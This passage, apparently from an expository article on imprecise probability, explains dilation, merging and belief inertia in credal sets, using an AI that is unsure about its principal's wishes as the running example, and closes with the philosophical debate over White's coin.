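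If a credal set is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted mixture of its members, and includes its boundary, then learning whether B happened can dilate A only if some member makes A and B independent. This theorem holds because dilation means that, after B, some member gives A a probability below the old lower bound. That member must have lowered its own probability for A, so its d is negative. Another member goes above the old upper bound, so its d is positive. As the weight in a mixture of the two shifts gradually from the first to the second, d changes continuously from negative to positive. Some mixture in the set therefore has a d of zero, which makes A and B independent.

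In the relayed-message example, the independent member is the one with r = 1/2. Suppose the AI knew instead that r was between 0.6 and 0.9. A "yes" would move q from 1/2 to between 0.6 and 0.9, and a "no" would move it to between 0.1 and 0.4. Both intervals are wide, but neither contains 1/2, so this isn't dilation. The AI's belief becomes less precise, but the AI still learns whether q is above or below 1/2. An unreliable message causes dilation only if the AI can't tell whether a "yes" counts for the plan or against it.

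Having an independent member is not sufficient either. If r is between 0.5 and 0.8, the set includes r = 1/2, but a "yes" takes q to an interval that starts at 0.5, so the lower bound doesn't move. Seidenfeld and Wasserman's sufficient condition is that, for each possible observation, some member gives A its lowest probability and has a negative d, and another gives A its highest probability and has a positive d. The observation then moves the first member's probability for A below the old interval and the second's above it. For example, suppose q is between 0.4 and 0.6 and r is between 0.2 and 0.8, in any combination. Some members with q = 0.4 lower it after a "yes" and others lower it after a "no", while some with q = 0.6 raise it after a "yes" and others raise it after a "no". Either message therefore widens the interval to between about 0.14 and 0.86.

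Some credal sets dilate without meeting this condition. For observations with only two possible results, Wasserman and Seidenfeld's 1994 review also gives a necessary and sufficient condition for dilation.

An agent can't normally be sure in advance that an observation will narrow its interval, though it can be sure that one will widen it. Caprio and Seidenfeld (2023), in *Constriction for Sets of Probabilities*, prove that if an observation has finitely many possible results, conditioning cannot narrow the interval after all of them. If the set includes its boundary, some member gives A its lowest probability. That member's probabilities for A after the various results must average out to its starting value, so at least one result leaves it at that value or below, and the lower bound cannot rise every time. This argument doesn't rule out dilation because the lower bound after different results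 can come from different members. In the relayed-message example, it comes from r = 0.2 after a "yes" and from r = 0.8 after a "no".

### Coins make dilation hard to avoid

Another of the 1993 results is that any credal set with a non-trivial interval for some event will dilate somewhere once the agent can also consider coins of known bias. Suppose an AI's probability that the principal wants the plan is between 0.4 and 0.7, and someone tosses a fair coin that has nothing to do with the plan. Let F be the event that the two "match", meaning that the coin lands heads and the principal wants the plan, or the coin lands tails and the principal does not. If x is any member's probability that the plan is wanted, then

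P(F) = ½x + ½(1 − x) = ½.

So F has a probability of exactly 1/2, but either result of the coin toss dilates that probability into an interval. If the coin lands heads, F is true exactly when the plan is wanted, so its interval becomes 0.4 to 0.7. If it lands tails, the interval becomes 0.3 to 0.6.

This works because 0.4 and 0.7 are on opposite sides of 1/2. If the interval for the plan were 0.6 to 0.8, one could add a second coin with a 5/7 chance of heads. The event "the plan is wanted and the second coin lands heads" would have a probability between about 0.43 and 0.57, so the fair coin could be matched with that event. A suitable bias will do the same for any interval above 1/2. For an interval below 1/2, one can start with "the plan is not wanted" instead.

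Events like F are contrived, and an AI deciding about a hotel doesn't need to track them. Wasserman and Seidenfeld acknowledge that a credal set prone to dilation will dilate some events, but may not dilate the one the agent cares about. In 1994 they had no measure of how often it would, but they knew of real cases, including one in an expert system, a program that reasons from rules supplied by human specialists.

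### The shape of the credal set

How much an agent's credal set dilates also depends on how its designers built the set. A common method in statistics starts from one central probability function and surrounds it with others. In a contaminated set, each member is a mixture of, say, 90% the central function and 10% any probability function. Such a set represents the beliefs of someone who mostly trusts a model but allows that it could be wrong in any way.

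Suppose the central function gives "the principal wants the plan" a probability of 1/2 and treats it as independent of some observation B that also has a probability of 1/2. At the start, the 10% can fall entirely on "not wanted" or entirely on "wanted", so the interval runs from 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55. Once the AI has observed B, the bounds are

lower: 0.9 × 0.25 ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.225 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.41

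upper: (0.225 + 0.1) ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.59.

The interval is the same if B does not happen. It widens because the 10% contamination could all have been assigned to whichever outcome the AI observed. Observing B rules out half of the central function's weight but possibly none of the contamination, whose share can grow from 10% to about 18%.

By Wasserman and Seidenfeld's formula, any amount of contamination produces dilation if the central function treats the two events as independent. An informative observation can prevent it. If the starting odds are even and B is a signal that the central function considers correct with probability a, 10% contamination causes dilation only when a is between 0.45 and 0.55. A signal with 60% accuracy moves the interval from 0.45–0.55 to about 0.49–0.67 or 0.33–0.51, depending on the result. The problem therefore comes from irrelevant facts. An AI with a contaminated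 set would become less sure about the hotel on learning whether it rained yesterday in a distant city, which seems to reflect a flaw in the set more than anything the AI has learned about the principal.

Density-ratio sets avoid this. Each member's relative probabilities for any two outcomes differ from the central function's by a factor of at most k. If the central function puts the odds of A at o, the odds in the set run from o/k to o × k. Conditioning changes o but not k, because it preserves the relative probabilities of the outcomes that remain. Both ends of the interval therefore move in the same direction as o, so the interval can never spread in both directions at once.

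The table compares how three sets that start from the same interval change after an observation that the central function treats as irrelevant. The second set contains every function that differs from the central one by at most 0.05 on any event.

| Credal set | Before | After either result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% contamination | 0.45–0.55 | 0.41–0.59 |
| Within 0.05 on every event | 0.45–0.55 | 0.40–0.60 |
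| Density ratio, k = 11/9 | 0.45–0.55 | 0.45–0.55 |

Seidenfeld and Wasserman prove that density-ratio sets are the only sets around the uniform distribution on an interval that never dilate, given a symmetry condition that the usual sets meet. In their 1994 review, they attribute this to the set's shape, not its size. In the relayed-message example, the credal set fits inside a density-ratio set with k = 4 over the four combinations of wish and message. The larger set starts with an interval of 0.2 to 0.8 for the plan and keeps it whichever message arrives. The smaller set ends with the same interval after either message, but it dilates because it starts at exactly 1/2.

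Unless k is 1, density-ratio sets give an interval to every event that isn't certain or impossible, so they can't represent a coin known to be exactly fair. Adding such a coin changes the set's shape, and the matching trick then makes the new set dilate. An agent that believes in fair coins can therefore be immune to dilation only if it gives up intervals altogether.

### A characterisation that failed

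The 1993 theorems leave a gap between the necessary and sufficient conditions for dilation. In *Demystifying Dilation*, Pedersen and Wheeler proposed a condition to close it. The condition holds for an observation if all the members that give A nearly its lowest probability after that observation have a negative d, and all those that give A nearly its highest probability have a positive d. They claimed that a closed and convex credal set dilates A exactly when this condition holds for every possible observation.

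Nielsen and Stewart (2021) show in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation* that this is false. Their example has four possible states and a credal set of two functions and all their mixtures. Let A be "the principal wants the plan" and the two possible observations be "yes" and "no".

| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| A, before | 0.625 | 0.250 |
| A, after "yes" | 0.273 | 0.833 |
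| A, after "no" | 0.923 | 0.056 |

The interval gets longer after either answer, and Pedersen and Wheeler's condition holds. But this is not dilation, because a "yes" raises the lower bound from 0.25 to 0.273. The first function gives the lowest probability after a "yes", and its d is negative because its probability fell from 0.625 to 0.273. But the old lower bound came from the second function. The faulty proof relied on the assumption that a member whose starting probability was close to the new lower bound must also have an updated probability close to that bound.

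Pedersen and Wheeler accepted the counterexample, and their *Dilation and Asymmetric Relevance* (2019) repairs the condition by comparing each member's new probability with the bounds of the whole set instead of with its own old probability. The repaired version is correct, but it comes close to restating the definition of dilation. Their more interesting observation is that dilation, unlike correlation, is not symmetric, because the same example does dilate in the other direction. The probability of a "yes" starts between 0.25 and 0.46. Learning that the principal wants the plan widens that range to between 0.20 and 0.83, and learning that the principal doesn't want it widens the range to between 0.06 and 0.89.

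The 1993 results still hold, as does the two-result condition in the 1994 review. Pedersen and Wheeler's claim is half right, because their condition is necessary for dilation but not sufficient.

### Instructions, habits and feedback

Most direct instructions won't dilate an AI's beliefs about its principal's wishes. When a user who understands the question types "yes, book it", the probability that they want the booking rises under every reasonable member of the credal set, though perhaps by different amounts. Dilation requires that it fall under some members. This might happen if the question contained a double negative, if the AI had mentioned two plans and "it" could refer to either, or if the message came through somebody with an interest in the outcome.

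Habits are more often ambiguous in this way. Suppose a principal has stayed at the same hotel on several trips, and the AI learns whether they stayed there again on the latest one. Another stay may mean that the principal likes the hotel or is about to tire of it. Wasserman and Seidenfeld's analysis of sets built from two probability functions shows how strong such a disagreement must be for every possible observation to widen belief. Both functions must be far enough from independence, in opposite directions, relative to how much they already disagree about the question itself.

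For example, one opinion could be that q is 0.55 and that another stay is a sign of liking that is right 65% of the time. The other could be that q is 0.45 and that the sign is right only 35% of the time. The interval of 0.45 to 0.55 then widens to 0.31–0.69 if the principal stayed there again and to 0.40–0.60 if not. With accuracies of 55% and 45%, another stay would still widen the interval, to 0.40–0.60, but a stay elsewhere would bring both opinions to exactly 0.5. Dilation, where either observation widens the interval, begins when the accuracies are about 60% and 40%.

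Truthful feedback can still dilate an AI's beliefs if the AI doesn't know how the principal chooses what to mention. Suppose the principal wants exactly one of three plans, each with probability 1/3. As in the prisoners' puzzle, the AI asks the principal to name one plan, either the second or the third, that it can discard. Whichever plan the principal names, the AI's probability for the first plan widens from exactly 1/3 to the whole range from 0 to 1/2. Asking directly whether the principal wants the first plan would avoid the problem, because the principal would have only one true answer.

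Dilation is more limited when the feedback is about how often a principal approves of something. Wasserman and Seidenfeld consider an unknown rate that falls into one of several equal bands. The agent gives each band the same exact probability but has no view about where in the band the rate lies. With ten bands, a single approval or refusal dilates only the probabilities of the two middle bands. For example, the probability that the approval rate is between 40% and 50% goes from exactly 0.10 to about 0.07–0.11 after an approval and to 0.09–0.13 after a refusal. For the bands further out, at least one of the two results moves the whole interval to one side of 0.10. As the bands become narrower, the part of the scale where dilation occurs shrinks towards zero.

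How far belief widens also depends on what the AI keeps in memory. If it stored only that the plan is wanted with probability 1/2 and that "yes" is as likely as "no", any message would widen its belief from 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1, as with Walley's onlooker. If it also knew that the relay is right between 20% and 80% of the time, the interval would be 0.2–0.8. If its designers tested the relay on questions with known answers and could put its accuracy between 60% and 70%, there would be no dilation.

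Whether that remedy is available depends on which of two kinds of range, distinguished by Wasserman and Seidenfeld, the AI has for r. The range may stand in for an exact figure that nobody has taken the time to work out, in which case more careful work on the model will shrink it and the dilation will fade. Or it may be a complete statement of what the AI believes about the relay, in which case there is no exact figure to work out and only new evidence about the relay itself could narrow the range.

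## Whether the widening lasts as evidence accumulates

A belief that widens after one observation could narrow again after the next, and an AI's reason to defer depends on what happens over many observations. More messages through a channel the AI cannot interpret will usually widen its belief further, but a few tests of known reliability can bring every member of the credal set close to the right answer.

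### More messages through the same relay

In the relayed-message example, q starts at exactly 1/2 and the relay's accuracy r is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose that r stays the same from one message to the next and that errors are independent. Each "yes" multiplies a member's odds that the principal wants the plan by r/(1 − r), and each "no" divides them by the same number. If there have been n more "yes" messages than "no" messages,

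odds = (r/(1 − r))ⁿ.

The multiplier is 4 for the member with r = 0.8 and 1/4 for the member with r = 0.2. After one "yes", q therefore ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. After two, it ranges from about 0.06 to 0.94, and after three, from about 0.015 to 0.985. One "yes" and one "no" cancel out in every member and return q to exactly 1/2.

An even balance won't last unless r is 1/2. If the relay is right 80% of the time, or wrong 80% of the time, it will report one answer more often than the other, and the interval will spread towards the whole range from 0 to 1. Every member except the one with r = 1/2 then converges on certainty about what the principal wants, but half of them converge on the wrong answer.

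### When the members of a credal set come together

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on merging concerns two probability functions. Schervish and Seidenfeld's *An Approach to Consensus and Certainty with Increasing Evidence* (1990, reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 1999) extends it to sets of probability functions. Stewart and Nielsen's *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence* restates the main result. The credal set must be convex and include its boundary, its members must agree about which events have probability zero, and all of them must be mixtures of a finite number of members. Every member is then certain that the largest disagreement in the set will shrink to zero as evidence accumulates.

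The proof only has to cover the finite list of members that generate the set. Each pair on the list merges by Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, so the largest gap between any two of them shrinks to zero. Every other member is a mixture of those on the list and remains a mixture of them after conditioning, so it can't fall outside their range. Without a finite list, every pair may eventually merge while, at each stage, some pairs are still far apart. Schervish and Seidenfeld could prove only weaker kinds of merging for compact sets in general.

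Stewart and Nielsen extend the result to Jeffrey conditioning, a rule for updating beliefs when an agent isn't certain what it observed, such as when an AI only half heard a reply. The extension requires further conditions, including that the agent's present probabilities equal the average of its future ones.

The relay's credal set breaks the condition about zero probabilities. The member with r = 0.8 gives probability 1 to the event that most messages in an endless run are right, and the member with r = 0.2 gives it probability 0. Both members give every finite run of messages a positive probability, so the conflict appears only in the limit. Stewart and Nielsen report a related theorem of their own that, when the usual assumptions are slightly weakened, two agents either reach consensus or end up disagreeing as much as possible.

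Members can meet that condition and still not come to agree about the plan. For example, the set could instead contain two members that are unsure about the relay, along with their mixtures. One gives r = 0.8 a probability of 80% and r = 0.2 a probability of 20%, and the other reverses them. They now agree about which events are impossible. After one "yes", q lies between 0.32 and 0.68, and after two it lies between about 0.24 and 0.76. If "yes" keeps its lead, the interval approaches 0.2–0.8 and stays there.

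The theorem does not prevent this because it assumes that the evidence eventually settles every question under consideration. The two members make identical predictions about the messages from the start, so their only disagreement is about what the principal wants, which the messages never reveal.

### Disagreement about one question and about all of them

Stewart and Nielsen (2022), in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, argue that Seidenfeld and others are mistaken to describe dilation as the opposite of merging, because the two involve different measures. Merging concerns the total variation distance between two members of the set, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event, whereas dilation concerns the probability of one chosen event. They define distention as occurring when every possible result of an observation increases the largest total variation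 distance in the set.

Their example of dilation without distention uses the matching trick with coins. Two members give an event G probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and both treat a coin as fair. Both give probability 1/2 to the coin matching G before the toss, and this dilates to 0.1–0.9 whichever way the coin lands. But the members already differed by 0.8 about G, and 0.8 is still their largest difference after the toss. The relay behaves in the same way. With a single message, the members with r = 0.2 and r = 0.8 differ by 0.6 beforehand about whether the relay will be right, and by 0.6 afterwards about whether the principal wants the plan.

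Distention can also occur without dilation. In another of Stewart and Nielsen's examples, one member gives four possible states probabilities of 10%, 20%, 10% and 60%, and a second gives them 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%. Their largest disagreement rises from 0.10 to about 0.17 if the agent learns that the truth is among the first two states, and to about 0.11 if it learns that the truth is among the last two. No event dilates. Stewart and Nielsen add that another common measure of the distance between probability functions does not rise after both results, so they advise caution about generalizing from either effect.

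Dilation is more relevant than distention for an AI deciding about a single plan, since the decision depends on the interval for that plan. Distention would matter more if the AI had to settle many questions about its principal at once.

Dilation can also be followed by merging. Suppose the coin in the first example lands heads, so that the matching event is true exactly when G is. If a 90% accurate test then supports G three times in a row, the interval narrows from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–0.99, then to 0.90–0.999, and finally to values above 0.98.

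### Dilation that survives unlimited data

Dilation can persist in a weaker sense even when the AI can learn the answer from the data. Suppose an AI uses noisy ratings to estimate how much its principal values a certain kind of hotel on average. With n ratings, the usual 95% confidence interval for that average has a width proportional to 1/√n. Before the ratings arrive, the AI assigns a probability of exactly 95% to the interval containing the true average, whatever its prior.

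In *The Extent of Dilation of Sets of Probabilities* (1994), Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman examine how this probability changes once the agent has seen the data. If the prior is a contaminated set, in which a small share of each member can be any probability function, the 95% probability dilates however large n is, as Luis Pericchi and Peter Walley had shown in 1991.

Suppose the central prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the rating errors also have a standard deviation of 1, and the ratings average 0. The 10% contamination can all sit on one value just outside the confidence interval. That value fits the data fairly well, whereas the central prior puts most of its weight on values that the data rule out. The contamination's weight relative to the central prior's therefore grows in proportion to √n, where n is the number of ratings. The lower probability that the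 interval contains the truth falls to 0.82 after 100 ratings, 0.36 after 10,000 and 0.055 after a million, while the upper probability rises towards 1.

Seidenfeld and his two co-authors report that there is no dilation in the limit if the interval is slightly wider, with a width that shrinks in proportion to √(log n / n) instead. In the calculation above, an interval about 2.7 times as wide as the usual one raises the lower probability after a million ratings to over 0.999.

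This kind of dilation would do little to keep an AI in doubt about a plan. Even the wider interval shrinks to a point as evidence accumulates, so if the average value is clearly above zero, every member of the set comes to assign a high probability to its being above zero. The AI stays uncertain only about whether the average lies in a range that keeps getting smaller.

### Belief inertia

A credal set can also fail to narrow because it was too wide to begin with. Suppose an AI's set contains every value of q strictly between 0 and 1. A positive result from a 90% accurate test multiplies each member's odds by nine. This raises a member from 0.5 to 0.9, but it raises another from one in a million to only nine in a million, and the set contains values even closer to zero. The interval therefore remains 0 to 1 after any number of tests. This is called belief inertia, and unlike dilation, it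 never widens the interval. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, credit Walley with the general result that maximally imprecise beliefs stay maximally imprecise regardless of the type and amount of data.

Walley's remedy is to make the agent ignorant about the next observation but not about everything. Suppose the AI is predicting whether the principal will approve the next request of some kind, and has seen k approvals in n requests. In his imprecise Dirichlet model, the bounds on the probability of approval are

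lower: k ÷ (n + s)

upper: (k + s) ÷ (n + s).

Each member of the set is equivalent to adding s imaginary requests to the data, and the members differ only in how many of those requests the principal approved. After n real requests, the width of the interval is s/(n + s), which is 1 before any data and shrinks with each observation. With s = 2, six approvals in eight requests give an interval of 0.6 to 0.8, a width of 0.2. Seventy approvals in 98 requests give 0.70 to 0.72, a width of 0.02. The remedy depends on fixing s. If the set included members with every value of s, some would always have too many imaginary requests for the real ones to have much effect.

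Piatti and colleagues show that the remedy can fail when the agent cannot directly observe what it is learning about. Suppose the AI reads approvals from a log, and each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong. Some priors in Walley's set give almost all their probability to the principal never approving anything. A single approval in a perfect log would rule that out, but in this log it could be an error. Ten such errors in a row have probability 10⁻²⁰, so a prior that gave all the alternatives together less than 10⁻²² would still give about 99% to the principal never approving after ten logged approvals. For a log of any length, the set contains priors extreme enough to stay near certainty in this way, and others that do the same for the principal always approving, so the interval stays at 0 to 1.

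Piatti and colleagues conclude that researchers may have to abandon this kind of near-total ignorance and look for starting beliefs that are somewhat stronger but still weak. This applies to an AI learning about wishes, because an approval is only a sign of what the principal wants. The AI can learn again if its starting range excludes values very close to 0 and 1. For example, if q starts between 0.01 and 0.99, three positive results from the 90% test move it to between 0.88 and almost 1.

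### Adding evidence of known reliability

The same test can counteract the relay's effect on the AI. The table shows q after three "yes" messages through the relay, followed by up to four positive results from a test that the AI knows to be 90% accurate.

| Evidence so far | Lower q | Upper q |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One "yes" | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Two "yes" | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Three "yes" | 0.015 | 0.985 |
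| Then one positive test | 0.12 | 0.998 |
| Two positive tests | 0.56 | >0.999 |
| Three positive tests | 0.92 | >0.999 |
| Four positive tests | 0.99 | >0.999 |

The test moves the whole set towards the truth because every member interprets it in the same way, but it does not change the ratios between the members' odds. The highest odds in the set are 4,096 times the lowest both after the third "yes" and after the fourth test. The interval narrows only because both ends approach 1. In *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces*, Caprio, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in a more general setting that conditioning need not reduce this relative distance, even when every hypothesis allows the evidence.

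They also prove that a credal set converges to a unique limit if each step reduces the differences between its members by at least a fixed proportion. A principal who changes their mind can produce this effect. If the principal's attitude has a 5% chance of flipping between messages, the interval for q shrinks by 10% each time. If the messages stopped, all the members would drift back to 1/2 and agree again, but only because the old messages would no longer be evidence about the principal's current attitude.

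If the relay keeps sending messages, the lower bound rises in the long run only if the test results outweigh them. Suppose the relay is in fact right 80% of the time and the principal wants the plan. One test per message is enough if the test is 90% accurate, but the AI would need more than ten per message if the test is only 60% accurate. With fewer tests, the member with r = 0.2 would assign a probability approaching zero to the principal wanting the plan.

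### When accuracy varies from message to message

The interval can also stay wide when every message is known to be more likely right than wrong. Suppose the AI knows that each message has an accuracy between 0.6 and 0.9, and it receives seven "yes" messages and three "no" messages. If the accuracy is the same for all of them, q lies between about 0.84 and almost 1. If the accuracy may differ from message to message, there is a member in which each "yes" is 60% accurate and each "no" is 90% accurate. The odds for that member are 1.5⁷ ÷ 9³, or about 0.023, so the interval runs from 0.02 to almost 1. More messages in the same proportion would make it wider.

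*Asymptotic Learning with Ambiguous Information* (Reshidi, Thereze and Zhang, 2025) studies a similar problem, in which an agent estimates a quantity from sources of uncertain precision. If the agent updates every prior in its set, each prior converges to certainty about a single value, but these values fill an interval. The agent's final estimate, which guards against the worst case, is generally wrong, and even slight ambiguity about precision can cause a large error.

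Discarding members that predict badly can reduce such disagreement. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach, 2021) points out that an agent that updates every member can't infer anything about the members themselves. Kovach instead proposes keeping only the members that assigned the observation a high enough probability, with a threshold that can depend on what the agent observed. The most extreme version, maximum likelihood updating, keeps only the members that assigned the observation the highest probability.

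*Improving Robust Decisions with Data* (Cheng, 2023) shows that discarding members can backfire, using an example about Netflix. Either every user has a one-third chance of liking a film, or each user has a chance of either 60% or 100%. If the first possibility is true, about a third of the users in a large sample will like the film. A hypothesis from the second group will fit such data better than the true one does, because it can assign a 100% chance to the users who liked the film and 60% to the rest. With enough data, maximum likelihood updating almost surely discards the true hypothesis, and Netflix then promotes the film too aggressively and does worse than if it had ignored the data.

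Cheng's own rule keeps the hypotheses whose average prediction is close to the observed frequency. It almost surely retains the true hypothesis in the long run, and Cheng proves that it also makes the ambiguity in Reshidi and colleagues' model vanish. With a rule of this kind, an AI receiving messages that are 60% to 90% accurate would eventually learn whether the principal wants the plan. If 70% of the messages over a long run are "yes", the principal must want it, because otherwise only 10% to 40% would be.

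*Bayesian learning with multiple priors and nonvanishing ambiguity* describes earlier models in which repeated observations of a single urn remove all ambiguity. It constructs a model with another selection rule, under which some ambiguity can persist.

No rule that drops members for predicting badly would help with the original relay. After a long run with 80% "yes", such a rule would remove the members with r near 1/2 but keep both extremes, because the run fits an accurate relay and a willing principal exactly as well as it fits a misleading relay and an unwilling principal.

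### A precise AI that cannot interpret the relay

An AI with a single prior faces the same obstacle. If its prior for r is symmetric, so that, for example, 0.8 is as likely as 0.2, a thousand "yes" messages leave q at exactly 1/2, just as one does. Doubt about the principal's wishes can therefore last without a credal set or dilation, as long as the AI can't learn from the messages which way to read them.

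But the precise AI's final level of doubt depends entirely on its prior. If it starts with an 80% chance that r is 0.8 and a 20% chance that r is 0.2, a long run of mostly "yes" messages takes q to 0.8 and leaves it there. The same messages would take q to 0.99 if it started with a 99% chance that r is 0.8. The messages can't show which of these priors is right. In *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, Lim (2026) treats this sensitivity as the reason for using a set of priors when data leave some features of a problem unidentified. A credal set shows how far the conclusion depends on an assumption the evidence cannot test.

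A credal set doesn't necessarily make the doubt last longer. Suppose the designers check the relay on unrelated questions with known answers, and it gets them right. The table shows where q ends up after a long run of messages, about 80% of them "yes", for different numbers of passed checks.

| Beliefs about r before the checks | No checks | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prior: 0.8 and 0.2 equally likely | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.985 |
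| One prior: 80% chance of 0.8, otherwise 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.985 | 0.996 |
| Set of priors: chance of 0.8 between 20% and 80% | 0.20–0.80 | 0.50–0.94 | 0.80–0.985 | 0.94–0.996 |
| Set with one fixed r per member, from 0.2 to 0.8 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 |

In the first three rows, the AI learns about the relay and its doubt fades at a similar pace. In the last row, the AI never learns about the relay and its doubt never fades, because each member assigns probability 1 to its own value of r. No check can change that, and updating every member never removes the wrong ones. This form of belief inertia about the channel makes the AI's doubt permanent, but it also makes the AI ignore good evidence that the relay works.

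A theorem of Lim's helps to distinguish dilation from the doubt that remains. When all the members make the same predictions about the data, averaging the updated sets over the possible results gives back the original set if and only if the members' disagreements about what the data can't distinguish are independent of one another. The set in the third row doesn't meet this condition, because a member that favours "wanted" after a long run of "yes" must favour "not wanted" equally strongly after a long run of "no". This link holds q at exactly 1/2 before any message arrives. Without it, q would start at 0.2–0.8 and stay there through every message, so the AI would end up with the same doubt without any dilation.

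## Arguments over whether an agent should let its beliefs widen

Some philosophers deny that an agent should ever hold the wide beliefs that dilation produces. Roger White argued in 2010 that dilation shows imprecise beliefs to be irrational, and his example has been central to the debate since. Pedersen and Wheeler's *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions* reports that Walley, by contrast, regarded dilation as surprising but reasonable.

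### White's coin

In *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, Topey retells the example with two characters, Mark and Jack. Mark has no idea whether a claim p is true, but he knows that Jack knows. Jack takes a coin that Mark knows to be fair and paints it so that Mark can't tell heads from tails. He then writes "p" on one side and "not p" on the other, and tells Mark that the true statement is on the heads side. Mark watches him toss the coin, and it lands with "p" facing up. Mark has now learned that the coin landed heads if and only if p is true.

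Suppose Mark's credal set contains every probability for p from 0 to 1, and one member gives p a probability of x. Every member gives heads a probability of 1/2 and treats the toss as independent of p. The calculation is the same as for the relayed message, with heads in place of "the principal wants the plan" and p in place of "the relay is right". The sides marked "p" and "not p" each have a probability of 1/2 of facing up. Seeing "p" moves the member's probability for heads to x, and seeing "not p" moves it to 1 − x.

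Whichever side faces up, Mark's probability for heads widens from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. If Mark is wrong to let his belief widen, the AI that receives the relayed message is wrong to widen its own.

White thinks that Mark is wrong. The coin is fair, and Jack's paint seems to give Mark no reason to ignore that. Topey sharpens the puzzle into five claims that cannot all be true:

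- Before the toss, Mark's probability for p covers the range from 0 to 1.
- Before the toss, his probability for heads is 1/2.
- Once he has seen "p" facing up, he has the same belief about heads as about p.
- Seeing the result does not change his belief about p.
- Seeing the result does not change his belief about heads.

An agent that conditions every member gives up the last claim, while White rejects the first and holds that Mark should have started with a precise probability for p. Pedersen and Wheeler connect this view with Laplace's principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when nothing favours any of them. Mark would then start with 1/2 for p, and seeing the result would change nothing.

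The last claim is not obvious, even for someone with precise beliefs. If Mark were 90% sure of p, seeing "p" face up should make him 90% sure of heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the result is irrelevant to heads only if the probability of p is exactly 1/2. White therefore needs a further argument that Mark's belief about heads should not change when his belief about p is imprecise.

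### The objection from reflection

That argument uses the reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. It requires that someone's probability for a claim, supposing they will later give it probability r, should already be r. The principle has known exceptions, such as when people expect to forget something or to think badly later. Topey holds that none of them applies to Mark, because Mark expects only to respond rationally to what he sees.

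Before the toss, Mark knows that his probability for heads will soon cover the whole range from 0 to 1, whichever side faces up. By the reflection principle, it should cover that range already. But he knows the coin is fair, so his probability should be 1/2. Topey concludes that the usual account of imprecise belief is inconsistent unless its defenders can show what is wrong with applying reflection here.

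The same reasoning shows that Mark can't avoid the problem simply by keeping his credence in heads at 1/2 and moving his credence in p to 1/2 to match. He would have to do this whichever side faced up, so reflection would require his credence in p to be 1/2 from the start.

Topey claims that any imprecision about p leads to inconsistency, but the reflection argument is harder to apply when the interval is not symmetric around 1/2. If Mark's probability for p is between 0.6 and 0.9, his probability for heads becomes 0.6–0.9 if "p" faces up and 0.1–0.4 if "not p" does. He doesn't know which interval he will have, so he can't adopt it in advance.

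Topey mentions a suggestion that Scott Sturgeon made but did not fully endorse: the principle of indifference could supply a precise probability in symmetric cases only. This would prevent dilation in White's example but not in every case. If the interval for p were 0.4 to 0.61, which is slightly asymmetric, the probability of heads would still widen from 1/2 to either 0.4 to 0.61 or 0.39 to 0.6. It would also be odd if so small a change in Mark's evidence determined whether his probability was a single number or an interval.

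### Joyce's reply and Topey's answer

James Joyce (2010) accepts that Mark's belief should widen. Topey quotes him as calling the result "entirely unavoidable on any view that allows imprecise probabilities". But Joyce denies that Mark will have the same belief about heads however the coin lands. A probability function in Mark's set that assigns 0.9 to p will assign heads 0.9 if "p" faces up and 0.1 if "not p" does, while one that assigns 0.1 to p will do the reverse. The two outcomes produce the same interval but different sets of probability functions.

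If Jack later told Mark that p is true, Mark would become certain of heads had he seen "p" facing up, and certain of tails had he seen "not p". On Joyce's view, Mark has no single future belief to adopt now. He learns from the toss that his belief about heads depends on a claim he knows nothing about.

Topey objects that this kind of difference doesn't normally stop reflection from applying. In his example, Mark remembers little of his birthday party. He thinks the probability that Amanda was there is 0.3, and that it is 0.7 for Becky and 0.7 for Carl. Jill promises to tell him tomorrow either that Amanda and Becky were both there or both absent, or that Amanda and Carl were both there or both absent. On Topey's figures, either message will raise Mark's probability for Amanda to 0.5. Mark's beliefs about how her attendance relates to the others' will depend on which message he gets, but he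 should still raise his probability for Amanda to 0.5 today.

The figure of 0.5 doesn't account for how Jill chooses what to say when both statements are true. If the three attendances are independent and she chooses at random, the correct figure is about 0.43. Topey's point still holds, because the figure is the same after either message.

The example doesn't settle whether reflection applies to intervals. A single probability function obeys reflection because today's probability is the average of the possible later ones. According to the encyclopedia, every member of Mark's set obeys it too. In the coin case, a member starts at 1/2 and moves to x or 1 − x with equal probability, and these average 1/2. The conclusion that Mark should start with the whole range from 0 to 1 also requires the assumption that an interval obeys reflection as if it were a number. The averaging argument doesn't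 support that assumption, and dilation is a counterexample to it.

Topey has a second argument. If Joyce is right, Mark's belief about heads after seeing "p" would differ from his belief about heads after seeing "not p". But after seeing "p", his belief about heads is the same as his belief about p, and after seeing "not p", it is the same as his belief about not-p. The toss doesn't change his beliefs about p or not-p, so Mark must have had different beliefs about them from the start, although he had no evidence for either.

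Joyce might answer that the beliefs do differ, because p and not-p can't both be true. Topey replies that heads and tails can't both happen either, and nobody doubts that Mark has the same degree of belief in each.

The two pairs differ, however, because every member of the set gives heads and tails the same probability, but only the member at 1/2 does so for p and not-p. The propositions p and not-p share only an interval. A defender of imprecise beliefs can say that equal evidence requires equal intervals, but that equal intervals are not enough for reflection to apply. The drawback is that an interval no longer fully describes what someone believes about an event. Mark's earlier beliefs already illustrate this, since he gave heads a probability of exactly 1/2, but his probability for "heads and p" ranged from 0 to 1/2.

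### Learning that two things go together

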